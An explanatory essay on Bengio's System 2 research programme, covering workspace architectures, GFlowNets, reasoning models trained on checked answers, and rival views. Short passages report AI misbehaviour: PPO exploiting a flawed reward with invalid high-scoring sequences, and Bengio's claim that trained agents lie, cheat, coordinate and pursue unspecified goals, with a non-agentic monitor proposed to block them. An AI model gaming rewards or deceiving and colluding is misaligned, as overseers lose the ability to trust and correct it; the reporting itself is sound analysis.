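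Bengio and Goyal give the example "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which mentions very few variables and makes a strong prediction. They contrast this with the difficulty of predicting one pixel of an image from three others. The comparison slightly understates how predictable pixels are, since neighbouring ones tend to have similar colours. One filter in the PNG image format predicts each pixel from three of its neighbours. But that rule only works where colours change little. It fails at the edges of objects and can't predict events such as a ball falling.

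The sentence is also incomplete. It is false for a ball that is on a string, in orbit or full of helium. Each exception involves another variable, which a speaker leaves out because the listener can be trusted to assume the usual case. A sparse graph is therefore a good approximation in ordinary circumstances, but a change in distribution may make a neglected variable important.

Sparse dependence is different from independence. Many researchers who tried to get networks to discover meaningful variables assumed that the variables were statistically independent. Each could then be described separately, so the 20 variables above would take only 20 numbers. On his keynote slides, Bengio objects with the example of a ball and a hand, which should have separate variables even though the ball's position depends heavily on what the hand does. If all the variables were independent, a network would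 have nothing to reason about, because knowing one would never help predict another.

Goyal and Bengio also cite evidence from image-generating networks whose top-level variables are independent of each other by design. Those variables generally have no meaning a person could name, but many units a few layers further down have one.

If each factor involves only a few variables, a reasoner can work through the graph one factor at a time and never needs more than a few variables in the workspace at once. Goyal and Bengio compare this to a computer processor, which may have billions of numbers in memory but performs each operation on two or three of them in its registers.

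### Rules that apply to any suitable object

A factor graph with a separate factor for every group of objects would still be wasteful. For ten balls on a table, it would need 45 collision rules, one for each pair, and none of them would cover a collision with a new ball. Goyal and Bengio want one collision rule that applies to any two balls. In their example, "if John is hungry, he looks for food" becomes a rule about any $X$ who is human and hungry.

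Attention can use queries and keys to determine which objects fit the open slots of a rule. The network stores the rule once, in one set of parameters, and fills in the objects when needed. It never has to build the full graph of every rule applied to every object, which would usually be far too large. Every collision also provides training data for the same rule, so the network should need fewer examples of each kind of ball.

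Classical artificial intelligence already had such rules, in logic-based languages such as Prolog. Bengio's slides list the problems he wants to avoid: classical programs didn't learn efficiently at large scale, didn't connect their symbols to perception, handled uncertainty badly and had no trained intuition to guide their searches. He wants to keep the variables and the reusable rules but have neural networks learn both.

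### The six biases

Goyal and Bengio propose two more inductive biases. One is that the causal chains people use for explaining and learning are short, even if they cover a long time. A driver who runs out of fuel on Friday can connect this directly to ignoring a warning light on Monday, without going through everything in between. The other is that perception should depend on context. Someone entering their own living room in the dark relies on expectations about where the furniture is, and someone looking for their keys sees the room differently from someone looking for a chair.

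Bengio and Goyal's table matches each bias with a technical property. The last column below adds examples of changed situations where the bias should help, by their reasoning.

| Proposed bias | What it means for the network | Changed situation where it should help |
|---|---|---|
| High-level variables play a causal role | It represents objects and attributes that an agent could act on | New lighting or a new camera, but the same objects |
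| Changes in distribution come from interventions | It looks for one or a few altered variables or mechanisms | Somebody has locked a door or introduced a traffic rule |
| Knowledge is generic | It applies one rule to every object of the right type | More balls than in training, or balls of a new colour |
| Dependencies are sparse | Each rule has only a few inputs | Irrelevant parts of the scene change, or familiar things appear in new combinations |
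| Causal chains are short | It links an outcome to a few earlier events | A longer delay between cause and effect |
| Processing depends on context | It combines goals and expectations with sensory input at every level | Fog, noise or darkness, or a new goal in a familiar place |

Neither attention nor the workspace is on the list. They are machinery for implementing it, and the same bias could have other implementations.

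The biases also depend on each other. For example, a network can't apply a rule to a new ball until it represents balls. Goyal and Bengio left open how to combine the biases. This matters because experiments that add one at a time may underestimate what the whole set could do. They thought researchers had made much progress on the first bias, with networks that separate a scene into objects, but that the others needed much more work.

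### Attempts to build the design

Some attempts to build in this structure are older than the list. *Neural Consciousness Flow* (2019) presented a graph version of the consciousness prior. In it, a thought consists of a few selected nodes and the links between them, and attention moves through the graph step by step.

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, including Bengio, tested the workspace more directly in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). They added a workspace to Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and to several modular networks, including the group's own Recurrent Independent Mechanisms. Their method uses the attention formula twice at each step. First, the modules write to the workspace, whose memory slots supply the queries while the modules supply the keys and values. In one version, only the few modules with the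 best scores may write. The workspace then broadcasts its contents to all the modules. Each module sends a query to the slots, which now supply the keys and values, and updates itself with what it gets back.

CATER is a set of videos in which a network must track an object that other objects may cover. The best workspace version identified the object's final position correctly 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary Transformer. This gain was about as large as the measurement uncertainty.

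The results on bouncing balls were much clearer. Goyal and colleagues started from SCOFF, a modular network that keeps objects separate from the rules for how they move, and measured how well it assigned different balls to different modules, with higher scores being better. Without a workspace, SCOFF scored 0.28. With one, the score depended heavily on the number of memory slots:

| Slots in the workspace | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
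|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of the balls | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

The errors in predicting the balls' movement followed the same pattern. Goyal and colleagues take the drop in performance at ten slots as support for limited capacity. It is some support, but two slots did worse than no workspace, so the capacity has to suit the task. The researchers had to find the right value by trying several.

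Only one experiment in the main paper moved a network to a different task. A workspace improved the performance of networks trained on one Atari game and then another, by a median of 13% on the first game and 11% on the second. The networks trained for ten million steps on the second game, however, so the experiment did not test adaptation from a few examples. The SCOFF version combined objects, reusable rules and sparse communication, but it did not represent interventions.

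Later projects have also implemented parts of the design. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025) trained a workspace model to perform operations such as addition by passing information between modules in several steps. The model still worked on values it hadn't met in training, whereas a Transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, largely learned to go straight from question to answer and failed on new values. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same inspiration to planning, with agents that attend only to the relevant parts of a situation. Neither is the unified system that Goyal and Bengio had in mind. In October 2025, *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* still called for new inductive biases, namely modular representations, an external memory and a way for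 networks to compute longer on harder problems.

### Does a network use the workspace it has?

An architecture can make a kind of reasoning possible without ensuring that training produces it. He and Wu tested whether it did, using the football example. In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. They take the message that the first module wrote for another story, where Bill has the football and is in the kitchen, and put it into the workspace. If the second module ignores the message, the answer will be "room". If the message contains the finished answer and the second module just passes it on, the answer will be "kitchen". Only a module that takes "Bill" from the message and looks up his location in its own memory will produce "hospital".

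In the main version of He and Wu's small language model, the answer was "hospital" or its equivalent in 97% of 2,048 such cases. The pattern also held, without retraining, in stories with twice as many people, objects and places. But He and Wu had deliberately split the facts between two modules and made the workspace the only connection between them. When one module could read all the facts, the trained network left its broadcast nearly unused. Two further models differed only in their training data, yet one passed on finished answers while the other combined knowledge. Neither ordinary accuracy scores nor cutting the channel distinguished them.

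For Goyal and Bengio's programme, this means a workspace is a weaker inductive bias than it appears. A network that passes on finished answers has several modules and a narrow channel, but it doesn't recombine knowledge in the way that was supposed to help in new situations. Whether a network learns to recombine it can depend on the data.

### A workspace that nobody designed

There is also evidence that training can produce something like a workspace in a network that wasn't designed with one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude, Anthropic's language model, looking for patterns of internal activity that make it more likely to use a particular word later. Only about 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.

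Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers replaced Claude's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match, so four different computations used the same pattern. In another test, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage. Claude named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so.

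Removing the most active patterns had similarly uneven effects. Claude could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning dropped to near zero under the heaviest version of the treatment. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced part of what the workspace does.

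This looks a lot like Bengio's division between System 1 and System 2, but the architecture is different. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate modules, and the broadcast runs from earlier layers to later ones in a single pass, without the loops that workspace theory ascribes to the brain. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) found related patterns in several families of models that process both images and text. In one such model, concepts became readable early in training, and the ability to select the concept a question required came later.

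These findings support Bengio's view that a small, widely shared set of contents is useful for reasoning, but they weaken the claim that engineers have to build it in. Goyal and Bengio described inductive biases as training data in disguise, and here a very large amount of actual data seems to have taken the place of a purpose-built design. The soft attention already included in Transformers also helped, as did training on sentences, which relate only a few concepts at a time, according to the argument about the falling ball.

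## Bengio's later work: networks that learn to sample explanations

A network could have all the structure that Goyal and Bengio asked for and still be unable to use it. Suppose someone comes home to a wet kitchen floor. With a good model of how kitchens work, they can evaluate any proposed explanation. They might doubt that a pipe burst, for example, because that would have left more water. But they also need a way to come up with explanations worth evaluating. If each explanation is a chain of ten steps with fifty possibilities per step, there are almost $10^{17}$ chains, far too many to try one by one.

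Write $d$ for the observations and $x$ for an explanation. The probability that $x$ is right is

$$P(x\mid d)=\frac{P(x,d)}{\sum_{x'}P(x',d)}$$

The world model gives the numerator. The denominator is the sum of the same quantity over every possible explanation, so computing it would take an exhaustive search. Hu, Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* that a chain of thought poses the same problem. A language model can easily score a finished chain that connects a question to its answer, but it can't easily write such chains word by word with the right probabilities.

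An older remedy starts from a guess and keeps altering it slightly. This works badly when the good explanations are very different from each other, because the search must pass through many bad ones to get from one to the next. The search also starts over with every question. From 2021, Bengio and collaborators developed an alternative, the generative flow network or GFlowNet, which learns from many questions how to propose good answers directly. They first used it to design molecules, which the network assembled from small building blocks. The reward was an estimate of how strongly each molecule would bind to a protein.

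### Probability in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and is trained to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward. If the reward of an explanation is $P(x,d)$, a perfectly trained network samples explanations with the probabilities in the formula above.

Suppose the wet floor has three possible explanations, with rewards of 1, 2 and 5. The network first samples whether the cause was accidental or deliberate, and then samples the details.

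| Explanation | Reward | First step | Second step | GFlowNet picks it | Reward maximiser picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pipe leaked | 1 | Accident, 3/8 | 1/3 | 12.5% | Never |
| The dog upset its bowl | 2 | Accident, 3/8 | 2/3 | 25% | Never |
| Somebody mopped | 5 | Deliberate, 5/8 | 1 | 62.5% | Always |

The "flow" in the name comes from a comparison with water. Eight litres enter the system. Three flow towards the accidents and five towards the deliberate act, and each explanation receives as many litres as its reward.

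Researchers have turned this picture into several training conditions. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed the one that most of the later language-model work uses:

$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})=R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)$$

Here $s_0$ is the empty starting point, $s_n=x$ is the finished object, and $Z$ is the total flow, which equals the sum of all rewards. $P_F$ gives the probability of each forward step, and $P_B$ gives the probability that a partly built object came from each of its possible predecessors. The flow along each route must equal that route's share of the reward.

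In the kitchen example, only one route leads to each explanation, so the product on the right is 1. For the leaking pipe, the left side is $8\times\frac{3}{8}\times\frac{1}{3}=1$, which matches the reward. When building a molecule, a chemist could attach two groups in either order and get the same result. $P_B$ then splits the reward between the two routes. Without this split, the network would produce that molecule twice as often as its reward warrants.

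During training, the network estimates $Z$ as well as the probabilities, and the loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Suppose the estimate of $Z$ is already 8, but the network still chooses evenly at both steps. For the leaking pipe, the left side is 2 and the reward is 1, so training makes that route less likely. For mopping, the left side is 4 and the reward is 5, so training makes that route more likely. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the sides match for every route, the network samples exactly in proportion to reward. In practice, the network tries only a tiny fraction of the routes and has to generalise to the others.

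The less likely explanations become useful when new evidence arrives. If the mop is dry, ten samples already drawn from the GFlowNet have a 99% chance of including at least one of the other two explanations, while ten outputs from the maximiser would all be the same wrong explanation.

In 2022, Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others also applied GFlowNets to learning causal structures. "Altitude causes temperature" and "temperature causes altitude" can fit the same weather data equally well. If they receive equal rewards, a GFlowNet will propose each half of the time, which accurately reflects that the data favor neither.

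A language model writes text one word at a time, so only one sequence of steps leads to each text. Whitammer and colleagues note that in this case GFlowNets are equivalent to an already known kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) that adds a bonus for variety.

### What this has to do with System 2

In April 2022, Bengio gave a talk called "System 2 GFlowNets" at the Santa Fe Institute. The workshop report, *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, describes GFlowNets as an architecture modelled on the global workspace. The message that gets through the bottleneck helps determine the next step, and the network can handle a new situation by reordering its states.

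This account mixes two ideas, the workspace and the training method. Whitammer and colleagues define a GFlowNet as any learner with a suitable step-by-step model and training objective, whether or not it has a bottleneck. The two ideas fit together because a network builds a sequence of thoughts step by step, but an experiment can support one without supporting the other.

Some participants doubted that such a system could learn causal relations without experiments. According to the workshop report, this depends on the application. An agent in a virtual world could run its own experiments, while a program trained to produce probable text could not.

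*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, a 2024 essay Bengio co-wrote, gives GFlowNets the more specific role of proposing conjectures in an artificial mathematician, while another program tries to prove them. The essay compares this to human mathematicians, whose intuition suggests ideas and whose deliberate thought rejects the incoherent ones. The results of this checking may in turn train their intuition.

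The reward would be how interesting a conjecture is, which Bengio and Whitammer try to define without asking people. They suggest that a good library of theorems is short, yet many other provable statements lie within a few steps of it. An ugly variant of a known theorem that proves nothing new would make the library longer for no benefit. A GFlowNet would look for all the interesting conjectures, whereas a reward maximiser would look only for the best one. Bengio and Whitammer concede that calculating the exact reward would take too much computation, and suggest approximations such as how often later proofs use a theorem. The essay contains no experiments.

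This method is in tension with the original argument for System 2. A trained GFlowNet doesn't search when given a question, because it did its searching during training. It is more like the driver who has memorised a route than the one who can plan with a map. After a local change, an engineer might only need to correct one rule in the world model, but the GFlowNet would keep producing explanations that fit the old rule until it was trained further. It helps in changed situations only if what it learned generalises to questions unlike those it was trained on.

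### Longer sums and harder proofs

Hu and colleagues tested this with arithmetic. They gave GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, a calculator that could only add or subtract two numbers at a time, so the model had to break longer sums into steps. The training problems had three or four numbers, while some of the test problems had five.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers (new) |
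|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 20 worked examples | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised training on worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO, a standard reward-maximising method | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The GFlowNet version was far better on both the four-number sums and the longer ones. But it lost almost half of its accuracy when a fifth number was added, while the supervised model, which started much lower, lost only about a third. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GFlowNet training taught the task better, but weaker evidence that it made the model less sensitive to change.

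The comparison with PPO depends on the reward, which came from the language model's own probabilities. These were a poor guide to which solutions were sound, and PPO found sequences that scored highly but weren't valid uses of the calculator. Sampling in proportion to reward limits this problem because the network doesn't concentrate on a single high-scoring sequence. A reward that checked the answer might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

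Another experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that the advantage is greatest when data are scarce. The task was to tell whether a film review states facts or opinions. With 20 labelled examples, GFlowNet training reached 81% accuracy and supervised training reached 69%. With 50 examples, supervised training was slightly ahead, at 90% to 88%.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *Flow of Reasoning*. They treated each reasoning step, rather than each word, as one step of a GFlowNet, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50 logic puzzles. They compared this method with STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions. Both methods got about 89% right on familiar kinds of puzzle. On puzzles from a different distribution, the GFlowNet version got 63% right and STaR got 50%, the score expected from guessing on true-or-false questions.

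However, when Yu and colleagues counted only answers with a fully correct proof, the lead on the unfamiliar puzzles shrank to 29% against 25%. Their reward also gave credit for each step that matched the reference proof, so the GFlowNet version had more detailed guidance than STaR. Such additions also helped in their block-stacking experiments, where the full method solved 78% of six-move problems, compared with 47% without the extra rewards for intermediate steps and 54% without an added local search. Hu and colleagues' word-by-word method solved 41%, about the same as the best supervised version.

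### When only the target number changes

In *Do GFlowNets Transfer?*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested as local a change as possible. They used a GFlowNet objective to train three language models on 20 problems from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. They then tested the models on making 42 instead.

They tested each model under nine sampling settings, with 50 problems and 20 attempts at each. Training raised the largest model's average success rate across these settings from 21% to 35% on the Game of 24. On the Game of 42, its rate was 35% both before and after training. The smallest model improved a little on the new game, from 13% to 18%, while the middle-sized model got slightly worse.

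The test is small, but the result counts against the idea that GFlowNet training produces reusable reasoning by itself. The models failed even though only one number in the problem, the target, had changed. A likely reason is that the target was 24 in every training problem, so nothing in training rewarded the models for treating it as a variable. This agrees with Goyal and Bengio's view that a learner needs changing environments to discover what can change.

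### Larger models

Later work has focused on making the method practical for long chains of thought. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted trajectory balance to answers of up to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a 32-billion-parameter model, it averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, another popular reward-maximising method.

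In theory, FlowRL's estimate of $Z$, the total reward, ties the probabilities to the rewards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, then replaced the network that estimates $Z$ with random noise, and the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. FlowRL's gains therefore can't come from an accurate estimate of the total reward.

Liu and colleagues instead calculated $Z$ from the group of answers that the model had just produced, and limited the influence of extreme cases. The seven-billion-parameter model then averaged 40.9%, against 32.5% with GRPO. An AI judge also rated the variety of its solutions at 3.9 out of 5, against 1.2 for GRPO's. With a stronger model of 235 billion parameters, accuracy was only one point higher than with GRPO, 83.4% against 82.4%, although the GRPO version had 100 training steps and theirs had 30. These are standard benchmarks,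 so the results are better evidence that variety is valuable than that the method copes with changed distributions.

### How Bengio's diagnosis has changed

In 2024, Bengio still held his 2019 view. The AI mathematician essay says that deep learning "still lacks something important regarding system 2 abilities", though it now counts robust uncertainty estimation among those abilities, alongside reasoning. GFlowNets suit this wider definition because sampling a range of explanations also shows how uncertain each one is.

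By September 2026, Bengio's emphasis had changed. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes how reinforcement learning teaches language models to produce a private chain of thought before they answer, and says this "looks like reasoning." He adds that these systems search, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, and that larger models with longer training search better. Reward-maximising training has thus produced much of the searching ability that GFlowNets were meant to provide. Bengio now objects that this training also produces systems that pursue goals nobody specified, and he calls for a different training framework.

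"Looks like" implies only that current models do something resembling System 2. It leaves open whether their reasoning still works when the distribution changes, which was the original test.

In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio dates his turn to safety to the release of ChatGPT. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its project, Scientist AI, aims to build an honest system that can act as a guardrail for other systems. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as a "non-agentic" system meant to watch, judge and block other models.

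This departs further from the 2019 agenda than the remark about reasoning does. Bengio originally wanted System 2 for agents, whose actions keep changing the data they encounter. He now wants a system that doesn't act on goals of its own. Such a system would cause fewer changes, but the models it monitors would keep changing, so it would still have to judge behaviour unlike anything in its training data.

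## Three rival views: scale, explicit symbols, and doubts about two systems

Many researchers who want machines to handle changing distributions reject Bengio's approach. Some think it builds in too much structure and others too little. A third group doubts that people have a second system for engineers to copy.

### The case for building in less

In March 2019, nine months before Bengio's keynote, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published the essay "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes this line to dispute it in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020).

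Sutton argues from history. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building in their knowledge of the subject or their beliefs about how their own minds worked. This helped at first, but as computation got cheaper, search and learning, which could use more of it, overtook the hand-built programs. The built-in knowledge had also made those programs harder to scale up. Sutton's advice applies to much of Bengio's programme. He warned against building in simple ideas about objects, space or other agents, and wanted designers to build only the methods by which a machine could discover such things for itself.

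Supporters of scaling also have an answer to the blue cubes. More pictures from a source without blue cubes would never help, but scaling up also means adding other sources, until almost everything has appeared somewhere in the training data. A situation that was out-of-distribution for a small dataset may be in-distribution for a very large one.

### How a model learns to reason from checked answers

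A model can generate its own training data when no dataset contains the answers. Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 this way, using reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) calls these reasoning models "System 2" models because they write long chains of thought.

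Take 17 times 24 again. From its earlier training on text, a language model has some idea of how people write out such a calculation. It now writes eight attempts, with some randomness in each. Suppose two of them end in 408. Those two get a reward $r$ of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, compares each attempt with the average of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

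The correct attempts score 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. GRPO also rescales these scores by how much the rewards vary. The training algorithm then makes every word of a correct attempt slightly more likely in its context, and every word of a wrong one slightly less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

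Nobody has to show the model which steps to take. Splitting a problem into parts, checking a result and giving up on a bad approach all become more common if attempts that include them succeed more often. The model can read everything it has written, so the text serves as working memory. This gives an ordinary network slow, sequential processing without a purpose-built workspace or a causal graph. One weakness is that the reward depends only on the final answer, so training also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

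With an exact checker, the method extends to mathematical proofs. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on some eighty million statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, language models edit draft proofs and Lean checks each edit. Its most capable version proved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. The success rate is low, but because these problems were open, the system could hardly have memorised their solutions.

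### What Bengio concedes to scale

Goyal and Bengio concede that inductive biases may matter less on very large datasets, but add that some may be equivalent to having exponentially more data. Suppose a learner has to copy strings of twenty zeros and ones. If it treats every string as a separate item, it has to see all of the million or so possible strings. If it assumes that every position follows the same rule, it needs only one string containing both digits. With strings of a hundred digits, no real dataset could include every string the first learner would need to see.

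Goyal and Bengio therefore call larger datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient". They also count soft attention, on which Transformers depend, among the inductive biases that deep learning already uses. So scaling has succeeded partly because of a bias that somebody designed. Sutton could accept this, since attention is a general method that kept helping as networks grew. The dispute is then about whether Bengio's further biases will do the same or be left behind, like the hand-written chess knowledge in Sutton's history.

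Bengio's claim that scale is insufficient was easier to defend in 2020, before training on checked answers produced long chains of reasoning in networks with none of his proposed additions. He now says the result looks like reasoning, but he can still defend the narrower claim that such reasoning breaks down too easily when the situation changes, or needs too many examples to recover.

### Marcus and the last digit

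Marcus thinks Sutton chose his examples from domains that are too closed. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike understanding a news story or the problem facing the Apollo 13 crew, who had to improvise an air filter. The objection also applies to training on checked answers. A program can check a sum or a proof, but it is much harder to write one that recognises a good plan in an emergency nobody foresaw.

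His simplest evidence against plain neural networks comes from copying binary numbers. He used a multilayer perceptron, a basic network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly but typically turned 1111 into 1110. Because each output unit has its own weights, what the network learned about the other digits could not correct the last one, which had only been trained to produce 0. People see at once that the same rule applies to all four positions.

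Marcus wants systems that represent such rules explicitly and keep an internal model of the world. A video game, for example, records where each character is and what they are carrying, and updates that record after every event. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had no such explicit record. Given a prompt in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, it gave the total as seventeen. Marcus predicted that systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2".

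If he meant that a system needs models that engineers design, this prediction has failed. Today's language models can count the frogs, and some help to prove open conjectures. If he meant that a system needs models of this kind, whether designed or learned, he may still be right, since large networks could have learned their own.

Bengio can handle the last digit without explicit symbols. If a network uses the same weights at every position, practice on the first three digits also trains the fourth. His reusable rules, which apply to any suitable object, extend this idea. But Marcus could reply that an engineer who makes all positions share weights has built in a rule with a variable, which is what he asked for.

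### The debate of December 2019

Bengio and Gary Marcus debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019, twelve days after Bengio's keynote. According to *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), a viewer's blog post, Bengio argued that deep learning could reach general AI within its own paradigm, while Marcus argued that it would need symbols and ideas from other disciplines. But AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports common ground on combining deep learning with other methods, and differences over terminology and history.

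The argument about words continued afterwards. The organiser's page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists five further contributions by Bengio and Marcus over the next nine days, including a definition of deep learning by Bengio and a reply by Marcus entitled "A research program is not a set of techniques". In MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, Marcus recalls Bengio saying that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. Under a definition that broad, a network that learned to manipulate variables would be a triumph of deep learning, but Marcus could call the same network a hybrid, and no experiment can settle which label is right.

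The underlying dispute is factual and concerns what networks can learn from data. Marcus wrote two months later that he was "quite sympathetic" to Bengio's work on learning causes from changes in distribution and on modular networks, but that "stronger medicine may be needed". Bengio expects networks with attention and shared rules to learn operations on variables from data. Marcus doubts they will do so reliably unless engineers also supply explicit knowledge and the machinery to reason with it. He points out that almost all the world's software already runs on symbols.

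Bengio wanted to keep symbolic AI's variables, reusable rules, systematic generalisation and division of knowledge into small exchangeable pieces. To avoid its weaknesses, such as symbols with no basis in perception, he wanted neural networks to do the learning, using distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern over many units. "Cat" and "dog" are just two different names in a classical program, but their patterns in a neural network overlap, so some of what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

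At a workshop three days after his keynote, Bengio (2019) also presented evidence that adding symbols doesn't guarantee good generalisation. His group had tested systems on questions that combined familiar phrases in new ways to ask about pictures of coloured shapes. Two ordinary networks struggled on six of seven tests. A hybrid that used a neural network to translate each question into a small program still struggled on the tests that involved logical operations. Running a correct program is reliable, but the hybrid depends on the network to write one.

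### What the hybrids have achieved

In 2021, Grady Booch, Francesca Rossi and colleagues proposed using Kahneman's two systems literally, as an architecture for AI. In the version Rossi's group later developed, fast solvers answer from past experience. A supervising component then decides whether to accept their answer or call a slow solver, such as a planning program that searches for a solution. Bengio wants a single network that learns both kinds of processing, while this design can leave the slow part to conventional software.

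The supervisor is the weak point when distributions change. A fast solver that has learned to tell patients from students by their age would be very confident that an old, healthy man was a patient. The supervisor would need some sign other than the solver's confidence to detect that the situation was new.

The evidence on changed data is encouraging but limited. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and describes results from a few structured tasks. Hybrids trained on short additions did better on longer ones than purely neural systems did. Hybrids also did better on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, when the test used more disks than the training. Another system generalized from small sorting and graph problems to larger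 ones.

In these cases, the size changes but the rules stay the same. Carrying a digit works the same way in the tenth column as in the second, so a system that has the rule can apply it as often as needed. Marra and colleagues therefore want research on how far the benefit depends on the encoded knowledge still being valid in the new setting. If the puzzle's rules changed, a symbolic program would fail until it had the new rules, although correcting one explicit rule might be easier than retraining a network.

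The review also describes how a hybrid can follow correct rules while its symbols have the wrong meanings. Suppose a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, because it should stop for both. If an engineer who doesn't know this reuses the system in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, it will drive at pedestrians. Bengio requires symbols to have a basis in perception, which is meant to prevent this, but Marra and colleagues show that connecting a perceiving network to the rules isn't enough.

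Symbolic methods are also limited by the computation they need. Exact reasoning under uncertainty may have to consider every combination of symbol values, and forty yes-or-no symbols have more than a trillion combinations. Approximations and clever search often help, so Marra and colleagues don't conclude that symbolic methods can't scale.

ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning with new rules. In each puzzle, two to six pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and no two puzzles share the same rule. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested a program without any neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which uses different puzzles. Case and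 Danger conclude that symbolic and neural methods work better together than alone, and they don't want to return to purely symbolic AI. However, the program started with built-in ideas, such as movement and counting, that the puzzle designers also used.

AlphaProof is hard to count as evidence for one view over another. Marra and colleagues present it as a combination of neural networks and symbolic tools, which is accurate because Lean, its proof checker, is a symbolic program. A follower of Sutton could equally claim it as an example of learning and search on a huge scale. Its success supports using explicit symbols to check answers, but it doesn't show that the network proposing the proofs has to reason in symbols internally.

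### One system or two?

Psychologists themselves have reservations about the two systems. Kahneman called them "fictitious characters", as Chuma and colleagues note. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who defend a version of the theory, consider it a fallacy to equate fast thinking with errors and slow thinking with correct answers. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the properties the theory groups together don't reliably occur together. An experienced driver's steering, for example, takes little effort or attention, like System 1 thinking, but is intentional and can be stopped at will, like System 2 thinking.

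Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber began with a dual-process account of their own, but by 2017 they had rejected the idea that intuition and reasoning are two different mechanisms. In Chuma and colleagues' summary, they hold that nearly all inference is intuitive, because people are aware of a conclusion but not of how they reached it. Reasoning is itself a kind of intuition about whether one thing is a good reason for another. On this view, people reason mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, so they are lazy and biased when they produce reasons and much stricter when they assess someone else's.

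One piece of evidence comes from a well-known card puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In one study, 9% of people solved this type of puzzle alone, but 75% of small groups solved it after discussion. In another study, more than half the participants rejected their own argument when the researchers presented it as someone else's.

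If Mercier and Sperber are right that people reason rather badly alone, engineers might improve reasoning more by having several systems criticise one another than by building a bottleneck into a single network. The bottleneck would imitate a person reasoning alone.

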